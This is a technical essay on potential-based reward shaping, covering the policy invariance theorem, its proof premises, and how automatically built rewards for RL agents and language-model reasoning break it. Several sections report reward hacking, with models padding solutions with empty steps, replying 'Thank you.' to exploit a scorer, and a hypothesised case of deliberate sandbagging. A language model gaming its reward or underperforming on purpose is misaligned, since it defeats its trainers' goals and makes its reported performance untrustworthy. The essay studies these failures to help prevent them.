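# Whether automatically constructed shaping potentials keep the policy invariance guarantee

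## The guarantee and the premises of its proof

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and it adjusts its behavior to collect more reward over time. Many tasks give reward only rarely. A robot that has to pick up an object and put it somewhere may receive nothing until the object is in place, so the reward doesn't distinguish between nearly all of its early attempts. Reward shaping is a common remedy. During training, the designer adds an extra reward for signs of progress, called the shaping term F, but still judges the agent by the original task reward R alone.

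The extra reward can also mislead the agent, because the behavior that maximizes R + F during training may not maximize R. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one kind of shaping term avoids this risk. The designer gives every state a score, its potential Φ, and rewards the agent with the discounted change in that score from one state to the next. The best policies then stay the same, a property known as policy invariance. Researchers now build potentials automatically, from demonstrations, human advice, the agent's own estimates or the judgments of language models, and they usually cite the 1999 theorem as their safety guarantee. They can rely on it only if their methods satisfy the premises of its proof.

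### Decision processes and shaped rewards

The theory treats a task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state s' given the current state s and action a, a distribution over starting states, a task reward R(s, a, s') for each transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A terminal state is one the agent cannot leave and where it collects no further reward.

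A policy π assigns probabilities to the actions in each state. The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards, R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 ten steps from now counts for about 0.35. The value V(s) of a state under a policy is the expected return from s. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes a in s and then follows the policy. These definitions follow *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022). An optimal policy has the highest expected return of any policy, and in every state it takes an action with the highest optimal action value, Q*. Subtracting the same number from all the action values in a state doesn't change which actions are best there, because that depends only on how the values compare with each other. The 1999 theorem relies on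 this fact.

Shaping replaces the reward R with R + F, where F is the shaping reward, and keeps the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) distinguishes two questions about the new problem: whether its solutions also solve the original one, and whether it is easier to solve. The policy invariance theorem concerns the first question, and there is much less theory about the second.

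The standard example of shaping gone wrong comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, in which Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent learned to circle its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 meters, collecting the progress reward on every lap.

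Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the 1999 paper, illustrates the bug with a short row of states. Each ordinary move has a reward of −1, the final move into the goal has a reward of 100, there is no discounting, and the designer adds 3 for every move in the right direction. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so the agent gains 1 on each round trip. It can repeat the trip forever and collect more than any finite reward at the goal. The fix is to give each state a score 3 higher than the one before it and to subtract 3 whenever the agent steps back. A round trip then totals −2, as it did before shaping.

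### The theorem and its proof

Suppose that the shaping term has the difference form

F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

for some function Φ of the state. Then every policy that is optimal for R + F is optimal for R, and every policy that is optimal for R is optimal for R + F. Any function will do for Φ. A foolish potential may slow the agent down, but it cannot move the optimum. The result had a precursor: according to the 2025 course notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus established something similar in 1975 under the name "transformation method".

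To see why it holds, follow the agent through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, and add up the shaping terms with their discounts:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away again. The second contributes γ²Φ(s₂) and the third takes that away. This cancellation is known as telescoping, and after T steps only the two ends of the sum remain:

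γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The first term, γ^T Φ(s_T), is the boundary term. If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the boundary term shrinks to zero over a run that never ends, and the whole sum is −Φ(s₀). The agent does not choose its starting state, so it cannot change this sum.

Now apply the same sum to a run that begins in state s with action a. Shaping changes its expected return by −Φ(s), whatever the agent does afterwards, and therefore

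Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s),

where Q' is the action value in the shaped problem. The equation holds for every policy, including the optimal ones. All the actions available in s lose the same Φ(s), and the best of them is still the best.

Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, develop the physics analogy that the word "potential" suggests. In a conservative force field, the energy needed to move between two points does not depend on the path. The total shaping reward likewise depends only on the first state, the last state and, because of discounting, the number of steps between them.

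Klassen reaches the same equation without summing over whole trajectories. His starting point is the Bellman equation, by which the optimal value of an action equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the best action value in the next state:

Q*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s') + γ max Q*(s', a')].

If we subtract Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation for Q*, then add and subtract γΦ(s') inside the expectation, we get the Bellman equation of the shaped problem, with Q* − Φ in place of Q*. The algebra works only if the value of Φ(s') used in the reward on arrival in s' equals the value subtracted from the action values there. A fixed function of the state always meets this condition, which is perhaps why the condition is easy to overlook once a program starts revising Φ during training.

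### A three-state example

In this example, the task has two nonterminal states, A and B, and a goal G that ends the run. From A the agent can only move to B. From B it can move back to A or on to G, and every move succeeds. The task reward is 1 for the move from B to G and 0 for every other move, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The potentials are Φ(A) = 1, Φ(B) = 2 and Φ(G) = 0.

| Move | Task reward | Shaping term | Q* without shaping | Q* with shaping |
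|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.9·2 − 1 = 0.8 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| B to A | 0 | 0.9·1 − 2 = −1.1 | 0.81 | −1.19 |
| B to G | 1 | 0.9·0 − 2 = −2 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

An agent that starts in A and goes straight to the goal collects 0.8 − 0.9·2 = −1 in shaping. An agent that moves back and forth between A and B forever collects 0.8 − 0.9·1.1 = −0.19 on its first round trip and 0.81 times the previous amount on each later one, which adds up to −0.19/(1 − 0.81) = −1. Both totals equal −Φ(A), as they must, so only the task reward makes one course better than the other. In B, the move to G is better than the move to A by 0.19 with or without shaping.

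The largest penalty in the table falls on the move into the goal because it cancels the potential that the agent built up on the way. The penalty looks perverse, but if a designer removes it, the theorem no longer applies. The theorem also guarantees that looping gives the agent no net advantage over the whole run. Bahrpeyma points out that it is too strong to say, as people often do, that a loop produces no shaping reward under the difference form. The move from A to B, for example, carries +0.8 every time the agent makes it.

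### What the converse rules out

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which later authors often overstate. They write in their abstract that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, any change to the reward that lacks the difference form may lead to suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP". So every other additive shaping term changes the optimum for some combination of transition probabilities and task reward, but it may still be harmless in a particular problem.

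In the three-state example, a bonus that does not come from a potential can be harmless or harmful, depending on the task. Suppose a flat bonus of 3 on the move from B to G replaces the potentials. No potential can produce this bonus, because zero shaping on the moves between A and B forces Φ(A) = Φ(B) = 0, and the goal also has potential 0, so the bonus would have to be 0. The bonus is harmless here because moving to G was already the right choice. Now suppose G is a pit with a task reward of −1, so the agent should stay out and shuttle between A and B forever. With the bonus, entering the pit is worth 2, so the agent enters. With the potentials from the table instead, entering the pit from B is worth −1 − 2 = −3 and shuttling forever is worth −2, so the agent stays out.

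The original version of the converse assumes that any state might follow any other, as if the designer knew nothing about the dynamics. That is unrealistic for a gridworld, a board on which the agent moves one square at a time. Jenner and colleagues weakened the assumption to require only that wherever two different states can follow the current one, different actions could lead to them. A designer who knows that the task is a gridworld, and is unsure only about where the walls are, therefore still has no safe additive alternative to a bounded potential in difference form.

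With one fully specified MDP the class of safe changes is much wider. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describes it exactly. A new reward R' has the same optimal policies as R if and only if some function Ψ of the state satisfies

E[R'(s, a, s') + γΨ(s')] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality for precisely the actions that are optimal under R. Here Ψ turns out to be the optimal value function of the new problem. The condition is of little help to somebody designing a shaping term, because checking it requires the list of optimal actions, and a designer who had that list would not need to train an agent. The difference form is attractive because one can verify it without solving the task.

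### Optimal policies, rankings and what the agent learns

"Shaping does not change the policy" can mean three things, and the theorem supports them unequally.

The weakest guarantee is policy invariance, which means that the shaped and unshaped problems have the same set of optimal policies. The difference form also preserves the whole ranking of policies, because it lowers every policy's expected return by the same amount, the average of Φ over the starting states. Skalse notes that two rewards with the same ranking always share their optimal policies, but two rewards with the same optimal policies can rank the other policies differently. For example, if state B had two more exits, worth 0.5 and 0.2, a bonus of 0.4 on the second would raise it to 0.6. The goal would still rank first, but the other two exits would swap places.

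The ranking matters in practice because real agents seldom reach the optimum. Klassen and the *Reward Shaping* notes both observe that, under the difference form, a nearly optimal policy in the shaped problem is also nearly optimal in the original, with the same shortfall in expected return. A shaping term that preserves only the optimal policies does not guarantee this for an agent that stops learning early. Skalse and colleagues extend the invariance to two standard models of agents that randomize on purpose. The first is a Boltzmann policy, which chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its advantage, and the second is a policy that maximizes reward plus a bonus for unpredictability.

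The third meaning is that the agent ends up with the same policy after a given amount of training, with or without shaping. The theorem does not imply this, and it would defeat the purpose of shaping, which is to change what the agent has learned by that point.

For simple learners it is possible to say exactly what that change consists of. Q-learning keeps a table of estimated action values. After each step it moves the entry for (s, a) a little toward r + γ max Q(s', a'), the reward just received plus the discounted best estimate for the next state. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two such learners. One receives the shaping term. The other receives no shaping, but its table starts out higher by Φ(s) for every action in s. On a given transition, the error that drives the first learner's update is

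r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a).

The second learner's entries are larger by Φ(s') in the next state and by Φ(s) in the current one, so its error is the same as the first learner's. If the two tables differ by Φ before an update, they therefore differ by Φ after it, and by induction they do so throughout training. In the three-state example, adding the shaping terms to the reward has the same effect as starting the table at 1 for A and at 2 for both moves from B.

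The potential is thus a first guess at the action values, which experience then corrects. Wiewiora warns that a potential covered by the theorem can therefore still make learning extremely slow. Earlier work had shown that, in tasks where the agent has to find a goal, starting values below the true ones can make the time to the first success grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In deterministic environments, optimistic starting values keep this growth polynomial.

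The equivalence assumes that both learners have the same experiences and choose actions by the differences between action values, not their absolute level. The usual rules for choosing actions satisfy the second condition, whether the learner always takes the action with the highest estimated value, does so except for occasional random moves, or draws actions from a Boltzmann distribution. Wiewiora extends the result to Sarsa, the algorithm behind the bicycle agent, and to related methods. But the argument requires a table with a separate entry for each state, and Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming that it carries over to neural networks, where an update for one state also changes the estimates for others. Experiments give some reason for this caution. Adding a constant to the whole potential should make no difference in theory, because it changes every return by the same amount, but Bahrpeyma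 cites work by Müller and Kudenko in which doing so measurably improved shaping for deep reinforcement learning.

### Where automatic potentials come from

The formula Q' = Q − Φ also suggests a good potential, the task's optimal value function, which in the three-state example is 0.9 for A, 1 for B and 0 for G. With this Φ, the shaped reward, including the task reward, is 0 for the move from A to B, 0 for the move from B to G, and 0.9·0.9 − 1 = −0.19 for the move from B back to A. The agent no longer has to look ahead, because the one mistake brings an immediate negative reward and the correct moves do not.

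Nobody has the optimal value function in advance, so designers approximate it. Ng and colleagues did this by hand for a grid on which a move succeeds with probability 0.8 and each step costs 1. Their potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, roughly the expected cost of getting there, and they also tried half that amount. Automatic methods replace the hand calculation with some other source of information:

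- The agent's own value estimates are the most direct substitute, and they improve as training goes on.
- Demonstrations can supply a potential that is high near the states, or the combinations of state and action, that an expert visited.
- Human advice usually arrives as approval or disapproval of particular actions, and a conversion step then has to turn it into a potential.
- Exploration bonuses, which reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar states, can go through a similar conversion.
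- Plans and formal task descriptions yield a potential that rises as the agent completes subgoals.
- Language and vision-language models can score a description or an image of a state, or compare whole trajectories, and a program can fit a potential to their answers.

### The premises

The theorem's premises concern how the potential enters the reward, not how good the potential is. A good estimate from a large model may therefore violate several of them, even though a random number assigned to each state satisfies them all. The proof for a fixed or changing potential needs the following.

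1. The shaping term must have exactly the difference form, with the same Φ at both ends and with the learner's own discount factor. Each cancellation in the telescoping sum pairs a credit with a debit of equal size, and anything that alters one side alone leaves a residual that the agent may be able to collect.

2. The boundary term must be harmless: it has to vanish, or at least come out the same whatever the agent does. In an endless task a bounded potential and a discount factor below 1 take care of this. Where episodes end, the usual convention is to set the potential of terminal states to zero. Without discounting, Klassen's statement of the theorem also requires that every policy eventually reaches the terminal state.

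3. The potential must not depend on the action. The choice in state s survives because every action there loses the same Φ(s). If the potential is a function Φ(s, a) of state and action, different actions can lose different amounts, and the order of the remaining values may change.

4. The potential must be computable from the state that the learner observes. If Φ depends on the path so far, one and the same state has several potentials, and Q − Φ(s) no longer defines a single value for each action. Bahrpeyma notes that the standard argument applies again once the state includes the missing information, for instance the current step of a plan.

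5. When the potential changes during training, arrivals and departures must match. The score that a state receives when the agent enters it has to be the score that the next shaping term subtracts when the agent leaves, even if the program has revised its estimate in between.

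## Progress bonuses that are not potential differences

The first premise requires a shaping term of exactly γΦ(s') − Φ(s). If a designer instead rewards the agent with a state's score whenever it arrives there, or rewards every increase in the score, the agent may earn more by never finishing. These rules use the same knowledge of the task as the difference form, and they may seem simpler to a designer who already has a good score for every state.

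### When looping beats finishing

In this version of the three-state example, the task reward for the move from B to G is a variable amount R_G instead of 1. An agent in B can finish at once or move back and forth between A and B forever. Without shaping, looping is worth 0, so finishing is better whenever R_G is positive. The table compares the two choices under four shaping terms, with the same potentials as before (1 for A, 2 for B and 0 for G).

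| Shaping term | A to B | B to A | B to G | Looping forever from B | Finishing from B | Looping wins if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score, Φ(s') | 2 | 1 | 0 | 14.74 | R_G | R_G < 14.74 |
| Positive differences only, max(0, γΦ(s') − Φ(s)) | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 3.79 | R_G | R_G < 3.79 |
| Discount omitted, Φ(s') − Φ(s) | 1 | −1 | −2 | −0.53 | R_G − 2 | R_G < 1.47 |
| Difference form, γΦ(s') − Φ(s) | 0.8 | −1.1 | −2 | −2 | R_G − 2 | R_G < 0 |

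The raw score is accurate, since B is closer to the goal than A. On its first round trip from B, the agent receives 1 for arriving in A and 0.9·2 = 1.8 for returning to B, and each later trip counts 0.81 times as much as the one before. The total is 2.8/(1 − 0.81), or about 14.7. Finishing ends these rewards, so the agent goes to the goal only if the goal is worth more than that. The problem grows with the discount factor, and at γ = 0.99 the loop is worth about 150. RL-VLM-F, a system that learns a reward from a vision-language model's comparisons of images, also gives the agent a learned score directly as reward.

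Keeping only the positive differences removes the penalty for stepping back. The agent gains 0.8 on every move from A to B and loses nothing when it returns, so the loop is worth 0.72/0.19, or about 3.8. Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle agent rode in circles for the same reason.

The missing discount is harder to spot. Around any loop the terms Φ(s') − Φ(s) add up to zero, so the rule looks safe. But we can rewrite it as

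Φ(s') − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s') − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s').

The bracket is the difference form, which doesn't change the optimal policy. The other part is a residual that the agent collects on every step. With γ = 0.9, the residual is a tenth of the raw score, so looping has a tenth of its earlier advantage, about 1.5 instead of 14.7. The original task reward of 1 is too small to outweigh this, so leaving out the factor of 0.9 would make an agent in the original example loop forever.

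Moving γ closer to 1 does not help much. Each residual reward shrinks, but later ones count for more, so looping's advantage approaches the average potential along the loop, which is 1.5 here. The residual disappears only if the learner does not discount.

If the potentials are negative, the residual becomes a penalty on every step until the run ends. Suppose the designer uses minus the distance to G as the potential, which gives −2 for A, −1 for B and 0 for G, and G is again the pit, with a task reward of −1, that the agent should avoid. With the discount omitted, entering the pit from B is worth −1 + 1 = 0 and shuttling forever is worth −0.53, so the agent enters the pit to escape the penalty.

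### One-time milestones

A designer can stop an agent from collecting a bonus repeatedly by giving it only once per episode, for example when the agent first picks up a key. The bonus can still change which route is best. Suppose the agent starts in B, the goal is worth 1, and the first visit to A earns a bonus m. Going straight to the goal is worth 1, while going to A first is worth m + 0.81, so the detour is better when m exceeds 0.19. The agent makes the detour only once and still reaches the goal, so the change can't be detected from the success rate alone.

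If the discounted bonuses in any run add up to between 0 and M, the best policy with the bonuses falls short of the true optimum by at most M in task return, because the bonuses could not make up for a larger loss. In the example, a bonus of 0.2 lowers the agent's task return by 0.19. The bonus does even less harm if every successful run has to pass the milestone, as with a key that opens the only door, because it then favors one successful route over another only through discounting.

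### Reward code written by a language model

In Eureka and Text2Reward, a language model writes the reward as program code, and nothing restricts that code to potential differences. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that the theorem covers neither system, so bad model outputs can change the optimal policy. It recommends that designers either use a potential or explain why they need the more general form.

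*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied how such code goes wrong in nine tasks from MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds, and four in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In the MiniGrid task DoorKey, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal while seeing only a seven-by-seven patch of squares. The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a Python function, based on a description of the task, that computed the training reward at each step. The function received the agent's observation, its last action, the task reward and other facts, such as the agent's position and what it was carrying. It could also store information until the end of the episode, which allowed one-time bonuses. PPO, a standard learning algorithm, then trained an agent on this reward, for 3,000 episodes in the grid worlds.

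In a second version of the method, the language model could revise its code up to three times. Before each revision, an agent trained for 500 episodes in a trial run. If the average shaped reward was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%, the program warned the language model of reward hacking, meaning that the agent was collecting reward without doing the task. If the average shaped reward was below 0.1 and the success rate was below 10%, the program warned that the bonuses might be too weak.

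Wang and colleagues found two recurring faults in the code: misunderstandings of the interface, such as confusing the numbers that stand for the agent's actions, and "reward flooding", in which small rewards on every step outweigh the reward for completing the task. One function for the larger DoorKey grid gave 0.02 for each step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and solved the task only about 5% of the time. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, receiving 0.02 on every step forever has a discounted value of 2, whereas reaching the goal in MiniGrid gives at most 1. A rarer fault was a bonus too small to guide the agent.

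The first draft of another DoorKey function gave the agent 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for every step holding the key. The agent succeeded 29% of the time in the trial run. The final version removed the reward for holding the key, raised the door bonus to 0.3 and added a penalty for standing still for more than 60 steps. The agent succeeded 99% of the time after full training with this version.

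The table gives average success rates in percent over ten runs for six of the grid worlds.

| Task | No shaping | Code without revision | Code with revisions | Reward written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8×8 grid | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
| ObstructedMaze | 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |
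| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |

Extra training does not explain the gain on DoorKey. The trial runs brought the total to as many as 4,500 episodes, but agents trained for 4,500 episodes without shaping succeeded only 4.7% of the time. When Wang and colleagues trained agents on every combination of five functions written by the language model and five random seeds, the choice of function accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation on DoorKey. In FourRooms and LavaGap, agents did worse with generated rewards than with none. The rewards there may have changed the optimal policy or only slowed learning, and success rates alone are not enough to tell which.

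The evidence that the warnings caused the improvement is weaker. When the language model received the numbers from the trial run without the warnings, success fell to 68.6% on DoorKey and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. A fixed list of common mistakes, including an instruction not to add per-step bonuses, brought it back up to 87.6% and 70.7%. Wang and colleagues then gave three language models the list and a full description of the interface before their first attempt. Revisions then produced no statistically reliable gain in any of six comparisons. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from telling the model in advance what to avoid.

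The warnings could also do harm. Two of the MuJoCo tasks reward an agent for running or hopping and have no success criterion, so the program recorded a success rate of zero and rewards of around 2,000. It reported reward hacking in every round, and the language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. On the hopping task, agents trained this way scored 525, compared with 882 for unshaped agents trained for the same number of episodes.

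Wang and colleagues state that their rewards have no policy-invariance guarantee. The code does not enforce the discount correction, it may contain penalties for standing still, and even one-time milestones can change which trajectory is best. This applies to the repaired functions too. A success rate of 97.6% shows that agents usually reach the goal, but they may still take a detour to collect a bonus.

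### Summed step scores in reasoning training

Rewards are also rare when language models learn to reason. The model writes out a solution in steps, and a program checks the final answer. To give feedback earlier, researchers use a process reward model, a second model that scores each step for correctness. The obvious way to use it is to add the step scores to the reward for a correct answer.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, found that adding a process reward model's step scores to the reward could ruin training. Before training, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct solved 24.90% of the problems in the MATH benchmark. Training on correct answers alone raised this to 30.58%. With the step scores added, accuracy fell to 11.16% after the first pass through the training data. On a question about the tenth term of a number sequence, the model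 wrote a few plausible headings and then kept adding steps such as "Step ready" and "Step nothing". The process reward model scored these at only 0.12 and 0.13, but any positive score increases the sum, and the whole solution received 146.42. This is the same raw-score problem as in the three-state example, where repeated trips to A add reward.

Adjusting for length did not reliably fix the problem. Gao and colleagues padded correct solutions with repeated or meaningless steps. Some padded solutions still received more reward than the originals when they subtracted a fixed amount for each step or divided the scores by the number of steps.

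*Stop Summation* by Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) reports that training on summed step scores failed even though the process reward model gave wrong steps negative scores. In one example, the model being trained wrote three planning steps, which scored well, and then made mistakes in the calculation. Training on the summed scores made the planning more likely and the calculation less likely, so the model learned to plan without solving anything. Training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the average over five benchmarks had dropped to around 30, below the model's score of 39.5 before training.

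Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum, so a solution's value is the score of its worst step. Adding steps can then lower that value but never raise it. Training remained stable for more than 200 training steps, and the best saved model averaged 49.3, against 48.3 for training on correct answers alone. Around training step 270, the model began to exploit the reward in a different way, by giving empty or irrelevant replies such as "Thank you." The process reward model scored these replies highly because it had no information about whether more steps would follow. Also rewarding correct final answers on a tenth of the problems gave the best result, 53.3.

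Two later surveys report similar behavior. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites studies in which models inserted many correct but unnecessary steps, or wrote hardly any steps, without becoming more accurate. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists meaningless repetition and extraneous reasoning as common forms of reward hacking.

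In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model earned reward for critiques that resembled those of human reviewers. Late in training it began to repeat identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The fix was to have the judge check for repetition before comparing critiques. In *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026), a model rewarded for longer reasoning padded its output with line breaks or repeated the same step. Phasing in the length requirement reduced the problem. Both papers report informal observations from their own training runs, not controlled experiments, but in these quite different tasks both models earned reward with repeated or empty text.

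### Differences between successive step scores

If summed scores reward padding, the theory suggests using differences between scores instead. Gao and colleagues tried this with a rule they named Delta, which rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. They drop the last step's score and use only the reward for a correct answer there. Over a whole solution, every score except the first cancels, so padding no longer increases the total. Accuracy on MATH recovered to 30.68%. Combining Delta with a cap on individual scores gave 31.44%, a little above the 30.58% from rewarding correct answers alone.

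Delta limits the total reward but does not preserve the optimal policy. It subtracts the next step's score from the current step's, the reverse of the order in the difference form, so the deduction for a step's score falls on the step before it. When the algorithm evaluates a step, it counts only the rewards from that step onward, which include the step's own score but not the deduction for it. Gao and colleagues prove that the return from any step but the last equals that step's score, times a weight, plus the reward for a correct answer. Under the difference form, the return would instead contain the potential of the text written so far, which is the same for every possible next step.

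In the experiments, a correct answer was worth 5 and the step scores had a weight of 1. A step scoring 0.9 would therefore be preferable to one scoring 0.4 unless the lower-scoring step raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points.

*SHAPE* (Ai, Shan and colleagues, 2026) uses a potential with a clearer meaning, the model's chance of success. At several points in a solution, the program makes the model stop and answer immediately a number of times, and the share of correct answers is the potential Φ. The paper compares this method with an earlier one, MRT, in which the bonus for a segment of the solution is R − Φ(s), the final outcome minus the potential at that point. It describes this bonus as telescoping, but the terms do not cancel in the formula as written. In a correct solution, every additional segment with a low potential adds to the total bonus.

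They argue that a model could exploit this by "sandbagging", or getting into difficulties on purpose and then recovering. As evidence, they show that under MRT, drops in potential became more frequent in bursts late in training. This fits the hypothesis, but the potential could also drop for other reasons. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they call the same reward "not hackable".

The shaping term in SHAPE is γₖΦ(s') − Φ(s), where γₖ falls from 1 toward 0.9 as the segment gets longer. The reward for a correct answer isn't discounted this way, so this is the reverse of the missing-discount error. Compared with the undiscounted difference Φ(s') − Φ(s), the shaping term has a residual of −(1 − γₖ)Φ(s'), a penalty that grows with segment length. Ai and colleagues approximate this residual using the potential at the start of the segment and call it a "reasoning tax".

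SHAPE deliberately gives up policy invariance because the original task reward does not penalize long solutions. The paper instead proves a weaker property, that every correct solution receives a higher total reward than every incorrect one if the weight on the shaping term is below 0.5. Compared with GRPO, a common method used here to reward only final answers, SHAPE raised accuracy by an average of about 3 percentage points across three models and shortened solutions by about 30%. But performance collapsed when γₖ was allowed to fall as low as 0.7, which the paper attributes to the model cutting its reasoning short to avoid the tax. The same incentive, in a more extreme form, leads the agent to jump into the pit.

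Other methods train models that search for evidence over several turns. *A²TGPO* (2026) describes a reward for each turn equal to the change in the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. This probability is the potential, and it changes as the model learns, even for the same evidence. *CIGPO* (2026) avoids that by using a frozen copy of the model, and it applies no discount from one turn to the next. The plain difference Φ(s') − Φ(s) is the correct form for a learner that does not discount, and a search that adds no information gets no bonus.

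*Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) proves that such gains add up to the initial uncertainty minus the final uncertainty. The final uncertainty depends on what the model did, so the sum still varies between policies.

*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) claims policy invariance for a bonus based on differences between successive scores of the model's thinking. In the paper's derivation, however, these differences sum to the score of the finished response, a boundary term that does not vanish. The model therefore receives a second reward for the quality of its response, and optimal policies could change whenever that score disagrees with the task reward.

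*Length Value Model* (2026) proposes a potential that predicts how much text the model still has to write. It states that the classical guarantee requires the task return and the shaping term to use the same discount factor, and the potential to stay fixed while the model trains.

### The case for bonuses without the guarantee

Step rewards can provide a signal when a reward for final answers provides almost none. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a model trained on an exact check of its steps improved its average score on unseen cases from 0.731 to 0.871 in 150 training steps. With a reward for outcomes only, 137 of the 150 steps gave it nothing to learn from, and its score drifted down to 0.714. The paper attributes the danger to verifiers that give too much credit for something the model can do. Cheng and colleagues also found a benefit from step rewards. After replacing the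 sum with the minimum, they matched the accuracy of training on correct answers alone in about 30% of the training steps.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect more from a bonus that is not a potential difference. For a tabular learner, a potential acts only as an initial estimate of the values, which experience corrects, whereas other bonuses influence the agent for as long as they remain in the reward. This lasting influence can help when the agent needs a long time to find the goal, but it can also mislead an agent that has already found it.

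The experiments do not show whether giving up the guarantee is worthwhile. Wang et al., Cheng et al. and Ai et al. compare their rewards with sparse rewards or other bonuses, and none tests the same score in the exact difference form. Their results show that extra feedback can help a great deal, but a correct potential might have helped as much.

Some of these bonuses are harmless in a particular task, which the converse of the theorem does not rule out. In the three-state example, a goal reward of 20 makes finishing the best choice under all four rules. A designer who knows roughly how large the task rewards are can use the limit M in the same way. A bonus of at most b per step adds up to at most b/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.0001 per step can therefore lower the agent's task return by no more than 0.01, but it may also be too small to help the agent learn.

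## Episode endings, clipping and normalization

A program can compute the shaping reward γΦ(s') − Φ(s) correctly on every step and still change the optimal policy. This can happen when the potential of an episode's last state is not canceled, or when the program clips or normalizes the rewards before the agent learns from them.

### The potential of the final state

Over an episode of T steps, the discounted shaping terms sum to γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The agent doesn't choose its starting state, but its actions determine where and when the episode ends. Unless Φ(s_T) is zero, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) therefore favors some endings over others.

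Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent is in a state with potential 2. One move leads to the goal, which gives a reward of 1 and has potential 0. The other leads to a dead end, which gives no reward but has a learned potential of 2. Both moves end the episode.

| Move | Task reward | Shaping term | Total | Total if the dead end has potential 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the goal | 1 | 0.9·0 − 2 = −2 | −1 | −1 |
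| To the dead end | 0 | 0.9·2 − 2 = −0.2 | −0.2 | −2 |

The agent chooses the dead end, as it would with any dead-end potential above 1/0.9, or about 1.1. If the dead end's potential is 0, the goal is better by 1, as in the original task.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) showed that the guarantee holds for episodes of any length if the potential is zero in the state where a trajectory stops. The same state can keep its usual potential in trajectories that pass through it. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) notes that the potential then depends on time as well as the state.

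Grześ had earlier suggested setting the last shaping term to zero instead of the last potential. This doesn't solve the problem, because the sum of shaping terms then stops one step sooner and leaves γ^(T−1) Φ(s_{T−1}). In the three-state example, if G is a pit with a reward of −1, entering it from B would give a return of −1 instead of −3. Moving back and forth between A and B would still give −2, so the agent would enter the pit.

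Without discounting, the terminal potentials don't have to be zero as long as they are all equal and every episode ends, because they then add the same amount to every episode's return. With discounting, that amount shrinks the later the episode ends, so a positive terminal potential favors early endings.

A neural network won't output zero at terminal states unless the program forces it to. A network that has learned to score progress from images may well give its highest scores to states at or near the goal, and it will also give high scores to dead ends that look similar. Bahrpeyma therefore advises designers to set the potential at terminal states to zero explicitly. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) does this by overriding the network's output at those states. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), which uses a learned potential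 for robotic manipulation, proves invariance by summing the shaping terms over an infinite horizon, where the boundary term vanishes. For an episode that ends, that proof holds only if the potential at the terminal state is zero.

The same problem can arise with several agents. Grześ analyzes a two-player game that can end with a payoff of 10, 9 or −10. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The −10 outcome is not an equilibrium, because the first player can switch to the route worth 9. A large enough potential on the −10 state turns that outcome into an equilibrium.

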